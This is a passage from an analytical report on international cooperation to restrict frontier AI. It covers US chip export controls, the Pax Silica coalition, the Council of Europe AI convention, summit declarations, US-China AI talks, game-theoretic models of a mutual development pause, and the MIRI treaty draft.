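While the first supplier is selling, the second would lose 2 by refusing to sell. Once the first refuses, the second would lose only 1, because its own refusal would now work. One supplier's joining therefore gives the other more reason to join, but the second still prefers to sell because the first one's ban has doubled its sales. A reward or penalty worth slightly more than 1 would persuade it to refuse. The first supplier gets 3 more when both refuse than when both sell, so it could offer up to 3 without ending up worse off.

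The second supplier's ban also gives the first a reason to keep its own. The first gains nothing from its ban while the second keeps selling, so it would do better to lift it. Once the second also refuses to sell, the first would lose 1 by resuming sales. The United States took a risk by acting in October 2022 before it had secured partners, and its controls on machines that other suppliers could replace would probably have been hard to sustain if no partner had followed.

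The controls also encourage China to make its own machines, because every foreign one it cannot buy leaves a customer for a Chinese manufacturer.

### The country tiers of January 2025

In its last days, the Biden administration tried to extend the controls worldwide with the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule would have required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, with terms that depended on the destination, the amount of compute and the buyer's security, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026). Eighteen close allies would have been able to buy with few restrictions, while China and other countries under American arms embargoes would have remained largely shut out. Most countries fell between these groups, and each would have had a cap equivalent to about 50,000 H100s for 2025 to 2027.

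A country in the middle group could have roughly doubled its cap by agreeing with the United States to align its export controls and technology security. Belfield's plan would similarly make chip imports conditional, but on certified regulation, whereas the US condition was mainly meant to keep chips and models away from rivals. A government could have met the US condition without limiting its own AI developers.

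The larger cap would have been a fixed benefit, which in the models can be enough for even the first state to join. But no country had to decide. In May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to apply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, arguing in part that the tiers would damage relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. The formal repeal came only in November 2026, in a new rule that says the old one "has never been enforced", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

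The tiers did not last long, which shows the risk in any agreement that relies on one supplier's promises. If a country has to rewrite its laws to get more chips, and expects an even chance that the next American president will cancel the offer, the promised chips are worth about half as much to it when it decides whether to accept.

### The controls in late 2026

The November 2026 rule deals with a gap in the earlier controls, which stopped Chinese companies from buying advanced chips but not from renting them in other countries. In Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the agency says it wants to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get around existing restrictions. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI in general.)

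Exporters now need a licence to supply chips to any data centre in the world that rents out more than a set amount of compute to companies from China or other arms-embargoed countries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of computing power, or about 750 H100s. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting a cluster between connected sites.

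This limit is far looser than the one in the draft by Scher and colleagues, which requires monitoring above 16 H100s. At 40% of their peak speed, 750 H100s would take about six weeks to reach that draft's ceiling for a new training run. The American rule sets no limit on what American companies or their allies may train. It also removes the earlier rule's export control on advanced models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves.

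Most advanced chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, because the United States thinks buyers there may pass the chips on to China. The same applies to the United Arab Emirates, except for approved companies. The Commerce Department can add more countries, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

For the five countries, the department will consider how effective their export controls are and how well they work with American enforcement, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*. The department may also restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. A government may therefore get more chips if it cooperates and lose trade if it does not, which raises v and lowers w. A treaty's founders might do the same, but here there is no treaty to join, and the United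 States alone judges who has done enough.

It is too early to know whether these terms will change any government's policy. Days before the rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister said that the country's data centres would have to disclose their AI chip imports and electricity use. The timing suggests that Malaysia may have expected American pressure, but it had other reasons to want that information, such as managing its electricity supply.

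The United States has loosened some of its direct controls. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that it now allows Nvidia to sell H200s, which are somewhat better than H100s, to China under licence. Nuclear suppliers also made an exception when they let India import reactors, but they wanted India as a partner, whereas China is the United States' main competitor. Other suppliers may find it harder to justify their own lost sales to China if American companies are selling there.

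### Pax Silica

In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a group meant to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. The United States signed the founding declaration with Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. The Netherlands attended the launch but did not sign at the time. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates signed in January 2026 and India in February.

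The declaration's members want a more reliable supply of the things that AI developers need. It is not a binding treaty and does not restrict anyone's AI development. Chatham House describes the group as a coalition built on shared interests in supply-chain security and economic advantage rather than democratic values. It cites AI policy researcher Anton Leicht, who thinks such a coalition may eventually prove stronger than one based on values.

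Several members could be useful to a restriction agreement because they control important parts of the chip supply chain. If they agreed to supply only countries that limit frontier AI, other countries would have few other suppliers. But signing does not guarantee a state access to chips, even from the United States. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates had both signed before the November 2026 rule imposed licence requirements on them. Israel was a founding signatory, yet Holland & Knight point out that the same rule bars Israeli chip designers from the "authorized" status open to companies from Taiwan and many allied countries. Unless a designer already has individual approval, its manufacturer may need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips.

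There is little evidence that any state joined Pax Silica because another had. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates signed within days of each other, much as the Gulf states did with the Kyoto Protocol, but an American official had already announced that both would sign. India also had its own reasons to seek closer trade and technology ties with the United States.

### The Council of Europe convention

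The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, wrote the first legally binding international treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The treaty opened for signature in September 2024, and countries outside Europe can join. Eunews reported that the organisation's secretary general hoped ratifications would follow quickly.

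The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). These are the signatures listed in October 2026 by the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*:

| Date | Signed by |
|---|---|
| 5 September 2024 | Andorra, European Union, Georgia, Iceland, Israel, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, United Kingdom, United States |
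| 5 November 2024 | Montenegro |
| 11 February 2025 | Canada, Japan |
| 27 February 2025 | Liechtenstein |
| 27 March 2025 | Switzerland |
| 15 May 2025 | Ukraine |
| 2 September 2025 | Uruguay |
| 9 December 2025 | Bosnia and Herzegovina |
| 27 January 2026 | Armenia |
| 8 May 2026 | North Macedonia |
| 15 June 2026 | Albania |

Only one of these 21 signatories, the European Union, had ratified the convention by then. It did so on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial meeting in Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026). *What Does AI Success Look Like* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) lists no ratifications, but its information dates from March 2026.

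The European Union is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts towards the five required but not towards the three that must come from Council members. None of the EU's 27 member states has signed separately, so those three would have to come from the fifteen other European signatories, unless new states sign.

The threshold counts states regardless of their size or their role in AI. Ratifications by Andorra, Liechtenstein, San Marino and Uruguay, alongside the European Union, would bring the convention into force. No single country can block its entry into force, as Russia could with the Kyoto Protocol, but the threshold does not guarantee that any state with a frontier developer will be bound.

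### Why the convention sets no limit on frontier AI

The Council of Europe's convention on AI requires states to assess and address the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to give affected people ways to complain. According to the Council, it does not apply to research and development, unless testing a system could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It also excludes national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It does not limit the size of the models that companies can train.

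States can also choose whether to apply the convention's obligations directly to private companies or take other measures to the same end. Norway chose direct application, Ukraine chose other measures, and the European Union said it would rely mainly on its existing AI Act. The convention allows governments to ban or suspend particular uses of AI, which they could already do without joining.

These terms require little of members, which makes it more surprising that so few states have ratified the convention. Portfolio suggests two reasons, drawing partly on the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh. Ratification often needs parliamentary approval and a review of domestic law, which takes time. Governments may also hesitate because, once the convention takes effect, its members will meet to interpret it and monitor compliance, and they could develop stricter expectations over time. Jimoh calls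 the convention "expressive hard law", meaning it has the form of a binding treaty but so far works mostly as a signal.

If so, signing may reduce the incentive to ratify. A government that signs can already say it supports the first binding AI treaty. Ratifying adds legal duties but brings few benefits while the convention is not in force. A signatory must still avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, but this obligation is much weaker than the duties of membership.

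The signing dates are not good evidence that one state's signature led to another's. Ten signatories signed together on the opening day. Canada and Japan signed on the last day of an AI summit in Paris, which probably explains their shared date. Seven of the fifteen European signatories are candidates to join the European Union, so they share a reason to follow its policies. The Union's ratification might still encourage them to ratify, but none had done so five months after it.

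Participation outside Europe is also uneven. Five of the eleven non-member states in the negotiations were Latin American, but none were from Africa or from South, Southeast or continental East Asia, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). Of those five, only Uruguay has signed. China did not help write the text and has not signed it.

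### Declarations from Bletchley to New Delhi

Governments have also endorsed a declaration at each of the four main AI summits since 2023. None of the declarations is legally binding.

| Meeting | Endorsed by | Notable refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the European Union, including the United States and China | – |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | 27 countries and the European Union | China |
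| Paris, February 2025 | about 60 countries, including China and India | United States, Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | nearly 90 countries and organisations, including the United States, China and Britain | – |

The Bletchley Declaration acknowledged that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, and promised cooperation on understanding the risks. Ministers at Seoul came closer to discussing limits when they agreed to work on identifying the point at which a model's capabilities would pose severe risks without adequate safeguards. They hoped to have proposals before the Paris summit. China took part in the Seoul meeting but did not join the statement, and its reasons are less clear than those behind the later refusals.

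The Paris statement was mostly about making AI inclusive and sustainable, and did not set the limits the Seoul ministers had in mind. The United States refused to sign it, and Vice-President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry. Britain also refused to sign, but for almost the opposite reason, saying the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

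Britain's refusal came alongside the American one, but no public evidence shows that Britain was following the United States. The prime minister's spokesman said he was not aware of the American reasons or position. This does not rule out influence, since a government would be unlikely to admit that it was following Washington.

The United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later, even though its delegation told the summit that it rejected global governance of AI. The declaration focused on access to AI and its economic benefits, and left countries free to decide how to act on it. Support grew from 28 countries to almost 90 as the declarations focused less on the dangers of frontier AI, which fits Barrett's point that states readily join agreements that require little of them. The hosts also invited different countries, so the totals are not directly comparable.

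Wide support for declarations has led to few binding rules. Schwab and colleagues examined the rules for general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer, including the European Union, and found that only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. None of the jurisdictions outside the European Union legally required developers to have their models evaluated.

### The US-China dialogue

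The United States and China have so far agreed only to talk about the risks of frontier AI and to warn each other about incidents. The two governments held earlier talks in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but the talks did not become regular negotiations.

The US and China discussed AI again at trade consultations in September 2026, in exchanges that China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) calls candid and in-depth. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington a few days later and agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House called the new talks the Super Intelligence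 Dialogue and said they would take place by November.

Shortly before the US and Chinese presidents were due to meet again in Shenzhen, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments would use their AI dialogue to warn each other promptly of serious incidents and exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He expected to advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

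Trump and Xi met there on 19 November for about an hour. Xi called for closer coordination against the safety risks of AI and said that it must always remain under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). The next day, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But VOA notes that no written statement from the meeting included this agreement.

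The two presidents discussed AI by the November deadline, but neither government is known to have announced a separate session of the dialogue. Whether the promised exchange took place depends on whether their conversation counts as one. The two governments have published no text that sets out obligations, and nothing they have described would limit a training run.

A warning channel is much easier to agree on than a restriction because neither side can free-ride on it. The channel works only if both take part, and taking part does not slow down either country's developers. Each government therefore takes part only if the other does, but any such channel requires this, so it is little evidence of whether either would accept limits if the other did.

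Even a channel carries risks for a government with a serious incident to report. Disclosing the incident may reveal what the government's most advanced systems can do, or that one of its laboratories has lost control of them. Its rival might respond by helping, taking precautions or hurrying to catch up. Governments will probably be more willing to report incidents that the other side would discover anyway.

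A stronger agreement looks unlikely under current policies. The United States issued its new chip rule in the week of the Shenzhen meeting, and two Chinese ministries objected to it. Trump said at the summit there that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Chatham House argues that the United States sees no reason to bind its companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home, and that China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to its models. These objections are about the drawbacks of joining, which either government might weigh differently after a serious accident. Chatham House thinks a crisis is the most likely route to lasting international rules.

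## Models of a pause agreement between the United States and China

A common objection to restricting frontier AI is that a state that holds back gives its rival the lead. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, called for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms humans at almost all economically relevant work. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, replied that a unilateral halt would "hand an enormous advantage to China". *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay, quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who in 2024 called hopes for an international safety treaty "fanciful".

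The objection is strongest against a state that stops alone. An agreement would bind both states, but each would still have to prefer it to racing and believe that it could catch the other cheating in time. Several recent models examine these decisions. The two governments are not known to be negotiating a pause, and experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected their dialogue to produce, at most, a way to report incidents.

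With only two developers, neither can free-ride as outsiders do in the emissions models, because a refusal by either one starts a race. An outsider's payoff, w, is therefore what it expects to get from racing.

### The two-party entry condition

In an appendix to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider a simple version of the decision, in which two rivals choose whether to join an agreement and then whether to stay in it. The agreement relies on AI chips with a built-in processor that could prove to other countries how the owner has used the chip.

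Suppose mutual restraint is worth 1 to each state. Let u be the value of winning the race, q a state's chance of winning if nothing goes wrong, and p the probability that the race ends in catastrophe for both. Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0. A state does at least as well by joining if

u(1 − p)q ≤ 1.

Aarne and Petrie use u = 1.5 and p = 10% as their example. With these values, a state joins if its chance of winning the race is no more than 74%. Two evenly matched states would each get 0.675 from racing, less than the 1 they would get from joining, so both join. A leader with an 80% chance of winning would get 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 from racing, so it does not join.

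Aarne and Petrie say that such a leader might still join on plausible values, which is true if the danger is somewhat greater or the prize somewhat smaller than in their example. The table gives the smallest probability of catastrophe at which a state would join:

| Value of winning | State with a 50% chance of winning | State with an 80% chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0% | 17% |
| 2 | 0% | 38% |
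| 3 | 33% | 58% |
| 5 | 60% | 75% |

If p is above 1 − 1/u, even a state that was certain to win would join. (The appendix gives this cut-off as 1/u, but the condition implies 1 − 1/u.)

The model's results depend heavily on u, which Aarne and Petrie set at 1.5 as a compromise. A government that valued territory and resources in direct proportion to their amount might set u between 2 and 10, while one that mainly wanted to keep its present position would set it near 1. They base the 10% on a 2023 survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, and on their assumption that an uncoordinated race would be more dangerous than that.

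The laggard could persuade the reluctant leader to join by offering it something in return. In the example, the laggard has a 20% chance of winning and gets 0.27 from racing, so the agreement is worth 0.73 more to it than the race. The leader needs only another 0.08 to join, so both would gain if the laggard offered anything between 0.08 and 0.73.

Aarne and Petrie do not say what the laggard would concede. It might accept a smaller share of the permitted compute, but this would make it easier for the leader to pull further ahead if the agreement broke down. It might instead open its markets to the leader's companies, although it could close them again later.

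The range of possible deals is smaller if losing the race is less bad than a catastrophe, as Aarne and Petrie think it probably is. If losing is worth 0.5, the leader gets 1.17 from racing and the laggard gets 0.63. The leader then needs at least 0.17 from the laggard to join, and the laggard can offer at most 0.37.

The same condition shows whether a member would stay in the agreement, with q now the chance that the first state to cheat wins. Aarne and Petrie argue that an agreement in which chips only report how they are used may be more stable than one in which chips block forbidden uses. If a state cheats when chips only report, its rival can respond at once with its own chips, which keeps q near 50%. If chips block forbidden uses, a state that found a way around the block could gain a lead while its rival's chips were still restricted.

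### When restraint also needs trust

Roussel and colleagues, whose paper has not been peer reviewed, use a more detailed model in which two states each choose once between pausing and racing. The state that reaches superintelligence first has a 15% chance of losing control of it if that state raced, which harms both states, and no chance if it paused. One state still reaches superintelligence first after a joint pause, so a pause in this model means developing it with full caution, not a permanent freeze.

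Four variables determine what the states do. The first is the capability gap between them. The second, the winner's advantage, is 1 if the loser gets nothing and 0 if it shares fully in the benefits. The third is the harm from losing control, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. The fourth is technological uncertainty. When it is low, even a small lead, or the extra speed a state gains by racing, almost decides who wins.

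The paper's formulas give these payoffs for each of two evenly matched states, if the winner takes everything and uncertainty is low (0.1 on the paper's scale):

| Cost of losing control | Both pause | It races, rival pauses | It pauses, rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.31 | −0.18 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 |

If the cost is 1, each state does better by racing no matter what its rival does, so both race, although both would prefer a joint pause. If the cost is 10, each state pauses no matter what its rival does. Roussel and colleagues call the first outcome Preemption and the second Safe Harmony.

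If the cost is 4, each state wants to do what its rival does, so a joint pause and a race are both stable. Both governments may want a pause and still race because each doubts the other, so a pause requires trust as well as shared interest. The paper calls this case Trust, and for evenly matched states it covers every cost from about 1.6 to 8.9.

The fourth outcome, Subversion, arises when one state is well ahead. Suppose the leader would have an 88% chance of winning if both made the same choice. Once the cost of losing control exceeds about 1.4, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, because it will probably win anyway and would rather win safely. The laggard can hope to win only by cutting corners on safety, so it keeps racing until the cost exceeds about 3.6. Above that, both pause, and the laggard does not need to trust the leader because the leader would pause in any case.

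Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, had already argued that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In Roussel and colleagues' model it can be either, depending on how bad a loss of control would be. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper on the United States and China, reaches a similar view. Mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome in his first model, and conditions for cooperation appear only when he adds risks that accumulate and threaten both countries.

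The exact cut-offs depend on uncertain inputs. If the loser keeps 30% of the benefits, a joint pause between equals becomes stable at a cost of 0.8 instead of 1.6. Doubling the technological uncertainty has almost the same effect, because neither state can be confident of winning a race. If racing carries a 5% risk of catastrophe instead of 15%, the cost has to reach 2.9 for the pause to be stable. The 15% comes from surveys in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. These surveys did not cover how much of the risk a government could avoid by pausing.

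Roussel and colleagues think that governments increasingly see a loss of control over AI as harmful. They cite open letters, opinion polls, the Bletchley summit and the founding of national AI safety institutes. These examples show growing concern, but they don't show that any government considers a loss of control worse than losing the race. Later summit declarations focused less on the dangers of frontier AI, which is evidence against the trend they describe. Roussel and colleagues also say that the room for a moratorium currently appears limited.

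### A pause that gets harder to keep

In Roussel and colleagues' model, neither state can respond after seeing what the other has done. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) asks how much time a state would have to respond if its rival secretly broke a pause. The paper was prompted partly by Plan A, a proposal by the forecasting group AI Futures Project for the United States and China to pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040.

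The model has a leader and a follower that is six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by picking up the leader's discoveries, which at first supply 81% of its progress. If the leader stops, the follower has less left to pick up as it gets closer, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six.

This partly answers the opening objection, because the leader could pause alone for almost a year and still be ahead. In the simulations, a 12-month pause by the leader alone, with safety research continuing, lowers the probability of a global catastrophe from 80% to 29%. A joint pause of the same length lowers it only slightly further, to 27%, but a joint pause can last longer. A two-year joint pause lowers the probability to 7%, and a three-year one lowers it to 2.3%.

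These figures apply only if the first country to finish development ends the danger from the other, for example by intervening to stop it. If the other country instead finishes too, a two-year joint pause still leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe.

Gan then models the agreement as a game. The leader proposes a level of monitoring, and the follower accepts or refuses. A refusal means a race, which is worth 1 to each country. If the follower accepts, both pay for the monitoring, and each then chooses whether to pause or to advance in secret. Before the cost of monitoring, the payoffs are:

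| | A country receives |
|---|---|
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| It advances, and its rival does not find out in time | 3.2 |
| Its rival advances, and it does not find out in time | 0.6 |
| Both advance, or one is caught in time and the other restarts | 1 |

Monitoring only has to catch cheating often enough to make it unprofitable. A country that cheats with a 32% chance of being caught expects a payoff of 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as if it had complied. If monitors have 12 months to catch the follower, the necessary monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 0.86, to 1.64, which is still well above the 1 it would get from a race.

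If monitors have less time to catch a cheat, they need a higher chance of catching it each month, which costs more. At 6.89 months, monitoring costs as much as the countries gain from cooperating, which is 1.5. With less time than that, the countries could still deter cheating, but they would rather race than pay for the monitoring.

The time available shrinks during the pause even if nobody cheats. The pause freezes both countries' capabilities, but their compute keeps doubling every six months. A secret programme that starts later therefore has more computing power and needs less time to reach the leader:

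| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.70 |

The catch-up time passes the critical 6.89 months at month 18.9. A government that reviewed its membership after then would want to leave, even though the visible gap between the two countries had not changed. Plan A's pause would last 60 months.

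Gan tests what would move this date:

| Change to the example | Last month at which both would cooperate |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never |
| A country needs two months to restart development | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |

Matched safety research makes the pause safer, which raises the payoff from cooperating to about 2.6. Cheating is then less tempting, and both countries will pay more for monitoring. Cooperation can hold with a catch-up time as short as 5.44 months. With cheaper monitoring, it lasts until month 31.8 of the example's 36-month pause. The game no longer applies after that, because the scheduled restart would come before a cheating country could catch up.

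Faster compute growth brings the date forward, so an agreement that also limited the production of new chips should push it back. The countries could also agree in advance to restart earlier or to tighten monitoring over time.

The dates are illustrative, not forecasts. Gan took the speed of development and the follower's lag from an AI Futures Project scenario, but had no evidence to guide his choice of the monitoring cost or the value each country puts on control. The monitoring cost covers only resources and omits the security risks of inspections that Coe and Vaynman describe. The model also treats a temporary lead as valuable in itself. If the follower cheated from the first day and the leader waited the full 36 months, the leader would still finish first, at month 39.6.

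Even when cooperation is possible, mutual racing remains an equilibrium, because each country will advance in secret if it expects the other to do so.

### Restraint without an agreement

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two rivals would slow down without any agreement. They model the rivals as profit-maximising firms, but think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

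Each firm chooses a development speed from 0 to 1 and can change it at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1. There is no danger unless the more capable firm advances beyond what safety research can handle, at which point a disaster may end both firms' profits for good. A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, while its rival's progress lowers it at the smaller rate β.

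Slowing to the speed of safety research has two possible costs. If both firms slow down, each gives up profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β). If one slows down while the other races, it gives up (1 − g)α, because its rival's progress continues to hurt it. The outcome depends on how these costs compare with the risk of disaster from racing. The table gives the cut-offs for α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5:

| Risk of disaster per unit of time | What the firms can do in equilibrium |
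|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Only race |
| 0.5 to 1 | Race or slow down together |
| Above 1 | Slow down, because constant racing is no longer an equilibrium |

Below the lower cut-off, each firm would rather race than slow down, even if its rival responds by racing too. Between the cut-offs, both prefer to slow down together, but a firm whose rival will always race does better by racing as well. Above the upper cut-off, a leading firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. (These results are for firms that look only at the current state of the race and not at past behaviour.)

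Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain. If g rises to 0.75, the cut-offs fall to 0.25 and 0.5, so at a constant risk of 0.6 the firms would no longer race forever. Intense rivalry also makes restraint easier. If β is 1.9 instead of 1, each firm's progress comes almost entirely at the other's expense. The firms then gain very little when both race, and the lower cut-off falls to 0.05. But racing remains possible up to a risk of 1, so each firm still needs to expect the other to hold back.

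So far, each firm can see its rival's capability. In another version, a firm can keep a new model hidden for a fixed time before deploying it. Take the same numbers, with a constant risk of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3. A firm that keeps pace with safety research earns 0.40 in the paper's units. If it secretly races instead, and its rival starts to race once it finds out, it earns:

| Time before the rival finds out | Payoff from racing |
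|---|---|
| Almost none | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.395 |
| 0.61 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.41 |

Restraint therefore fails if firms can hide their progress for longer than about 0.61 units of time. The rival then responds too late to remove the cheat's lead, and the cheat profits from it until a disaster happens. If the risk is above the upper cut-off, restraint can survive any delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the delay by letting outside evaluators track their unreleased models. A government would find such tracking harder to accept from a foreign rival than a company would from an independent evaluator.

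Firms in the model care about a disaster only because it ends their profits. Governments presumably also care about their citizens' lives, which should make them more willing to slow down.

### Why the models disagree

The models differ on which state is likely to refuse. In Aarne and Petrie's model, it is the leader, which gives up its advantage by joining because mutual restraint has a payoff of 1 for each state, no matter how far ahead one of them was. In Gan's model, a country that expects more control after a race also expects more under the agreement, so a strong leader gains by cooperating, while the follower is tempted to cheat. If the leader would end up with 60% of control instead of 50%, cooperation lasts only until month 2.9.

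Founders would therefore need to know whether their agreement preserves the leader's advantage or shares it. A pause that only freezes capabilities preserves it, at least at first, so the follower may need the concessions. An agreement that pools the technology in a joint laboratory is closer to what Aarne and Petrie assume.

The models also differ on whether an agreement is easier between equals. In Aarne and Petrie's example, equal rivals readily join because neither expects to win. In Gan's model, agreement is harder between equals because they have the least time to respond to cheating. A follower with as much compute as the leader, but still six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months, so cooperation could not start at the original monitoring cost but could at half that cost. If the two were also equal in capability, any secret advance would immediately put the cheater ahead, so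 an agreement could work only if a small lead was not decisive.

Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official quoted by Voice of America, thinks the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If he is right, the leading country's reluctance to join may be less of a problem for an agreement than slow or expensive detection of violations.

The agreement in Gan's model expires because compute keeps growing during the pause, which makes a secret programme faster every month. Restraint can last forever in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where the maximum speed is fixed and both firms advance as safety research does. If Fudenberg and Koh's model is closer to the truth, gradual, supervised progress might be easier to sustain than a complete freeze.

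Greater danger generally makes restraint more attractive in these models, whereas in the ten-state example it shrank the agreement. But greater danger can also weaken an agreement between two countries. Gan's game assumes milder risks than his simulations do. Under the simulated risks, a race is so deadly at first that the leader would rather tolerate cheating than restart its own programme, so its threat to restart does not deter the follower. The threat becomes credible after 6.1 months of safety research, but cooperation then lasts only until month 10.4.

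All of these models treat each country as a single decision-maker with fixed aims. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American government also has to think about the next election, which may lead it to put short-term policy ahead of the country's long-term interest.

### What a third developer would change

All four main models have two players, so they do not show what happens if a third developer stays out of the agreement. Roussel and colleagues expect, from earlier work on AI races, that more players would make a pause rational in fewer cases, but they did not test this.

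Aarne and Petrie's condition can be used to estimate roughly how much risk from an outside developer two states would accept and still agree to pause. Suppose there is a chance t that an outside developer causes a catastrophe or wins the race while the two states are pausing, which leaves both with nothing. The agreement is then worth 1 − t to each state. Two evenly matched states that would each get 0.675 from racing still join if t is no more than 32.5%. But a leader with a 70% chance of winning would get 0.945 from racing, so it joins only if t is 5.5% or less. This calculation assumes that the outside developer would not affect a race between the two states, which is unlikely if it is close behind them.

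The risk from an outsider would also grow during the pause. A third developer could learn from the two leaders' existing work, as Gan's follower does, and its compute would keep increasing. The United States and China might then have to end the pause even though both had complied with it.

If a third developer joined, a state might leave in the hope that the other two would continue the pause without it, as in Ray and Vohra's public-good example. A state in a two-member agreement can't expect this, because its departure would end the agreement. The remaining two would have to decide whether to resume development, and each might prefer that the other be the one to respond. None of the four models shows whether the threat to resume would still be believable with three members.

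Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers an agreement between China and the members of NATO, with some less capable states outside. Finke expects the signatories to put pressure on these states, because dangerous AI development anywhere threatens everyone, and thinks every state able to host frontier development would probably sign. Whether they do depends on how the founding signatories treat outside states and on timing, since pressure that took several years to work could come too late for a pause like the one in Gan's example.

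## Two treaty proposals with different founding members

Two detailed proposals for an AI restriction agreement differ on who should start it. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, whose compute limits the opening section described, the United States and China found the agreement and then bring in all other countries. The other proposal comes from Conjecture and ControlAI, two AI safety organisations. In it, middle powers, which cannot compete at the frontier, start the agreement without the superpowers and then pressure them to join. The rules for members could be much the same in both, because Conjecture and ControlAI suggest borrowing the monitoring system from the Scher draft.

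### A council of two

The draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) puts an Executive Council in charge, whose first members, the United States and China, each have a veto. The council sets policy, adopts the budget and approves inspections of suspicious sites, while a technical body runs the monitoring. In every member country, any training run large enough to need approval must get it from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

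Other members can recommend amendments, but the council alone decides whether to adopt them. A state that joins accepts terms that two other governments can later rewrite, whereas an amendment to the Montreal Protocol binds only the states that ratify it. Scher and colleagues expect powerful states to join only if the agreement serves their interests, and they leave open which of these states would get council seats. The founders could offer a seat as a reward for joining early, but each added seat would bring another veto and make it harder for the council to respond to new technology.

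Taiwan is a special case because it makes most of the world's AI chips but its status as a state is disputed. The draft suggests copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangement. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, but it says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it lets international inspectors in under an agreement with the United States and the IAEA. Taiwan might similarly accept an AI agreement's obligations without formally becoming a member.

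The draft also sketches six stages through which the agreement could develop, as an illustration rather than a recommendation:

| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
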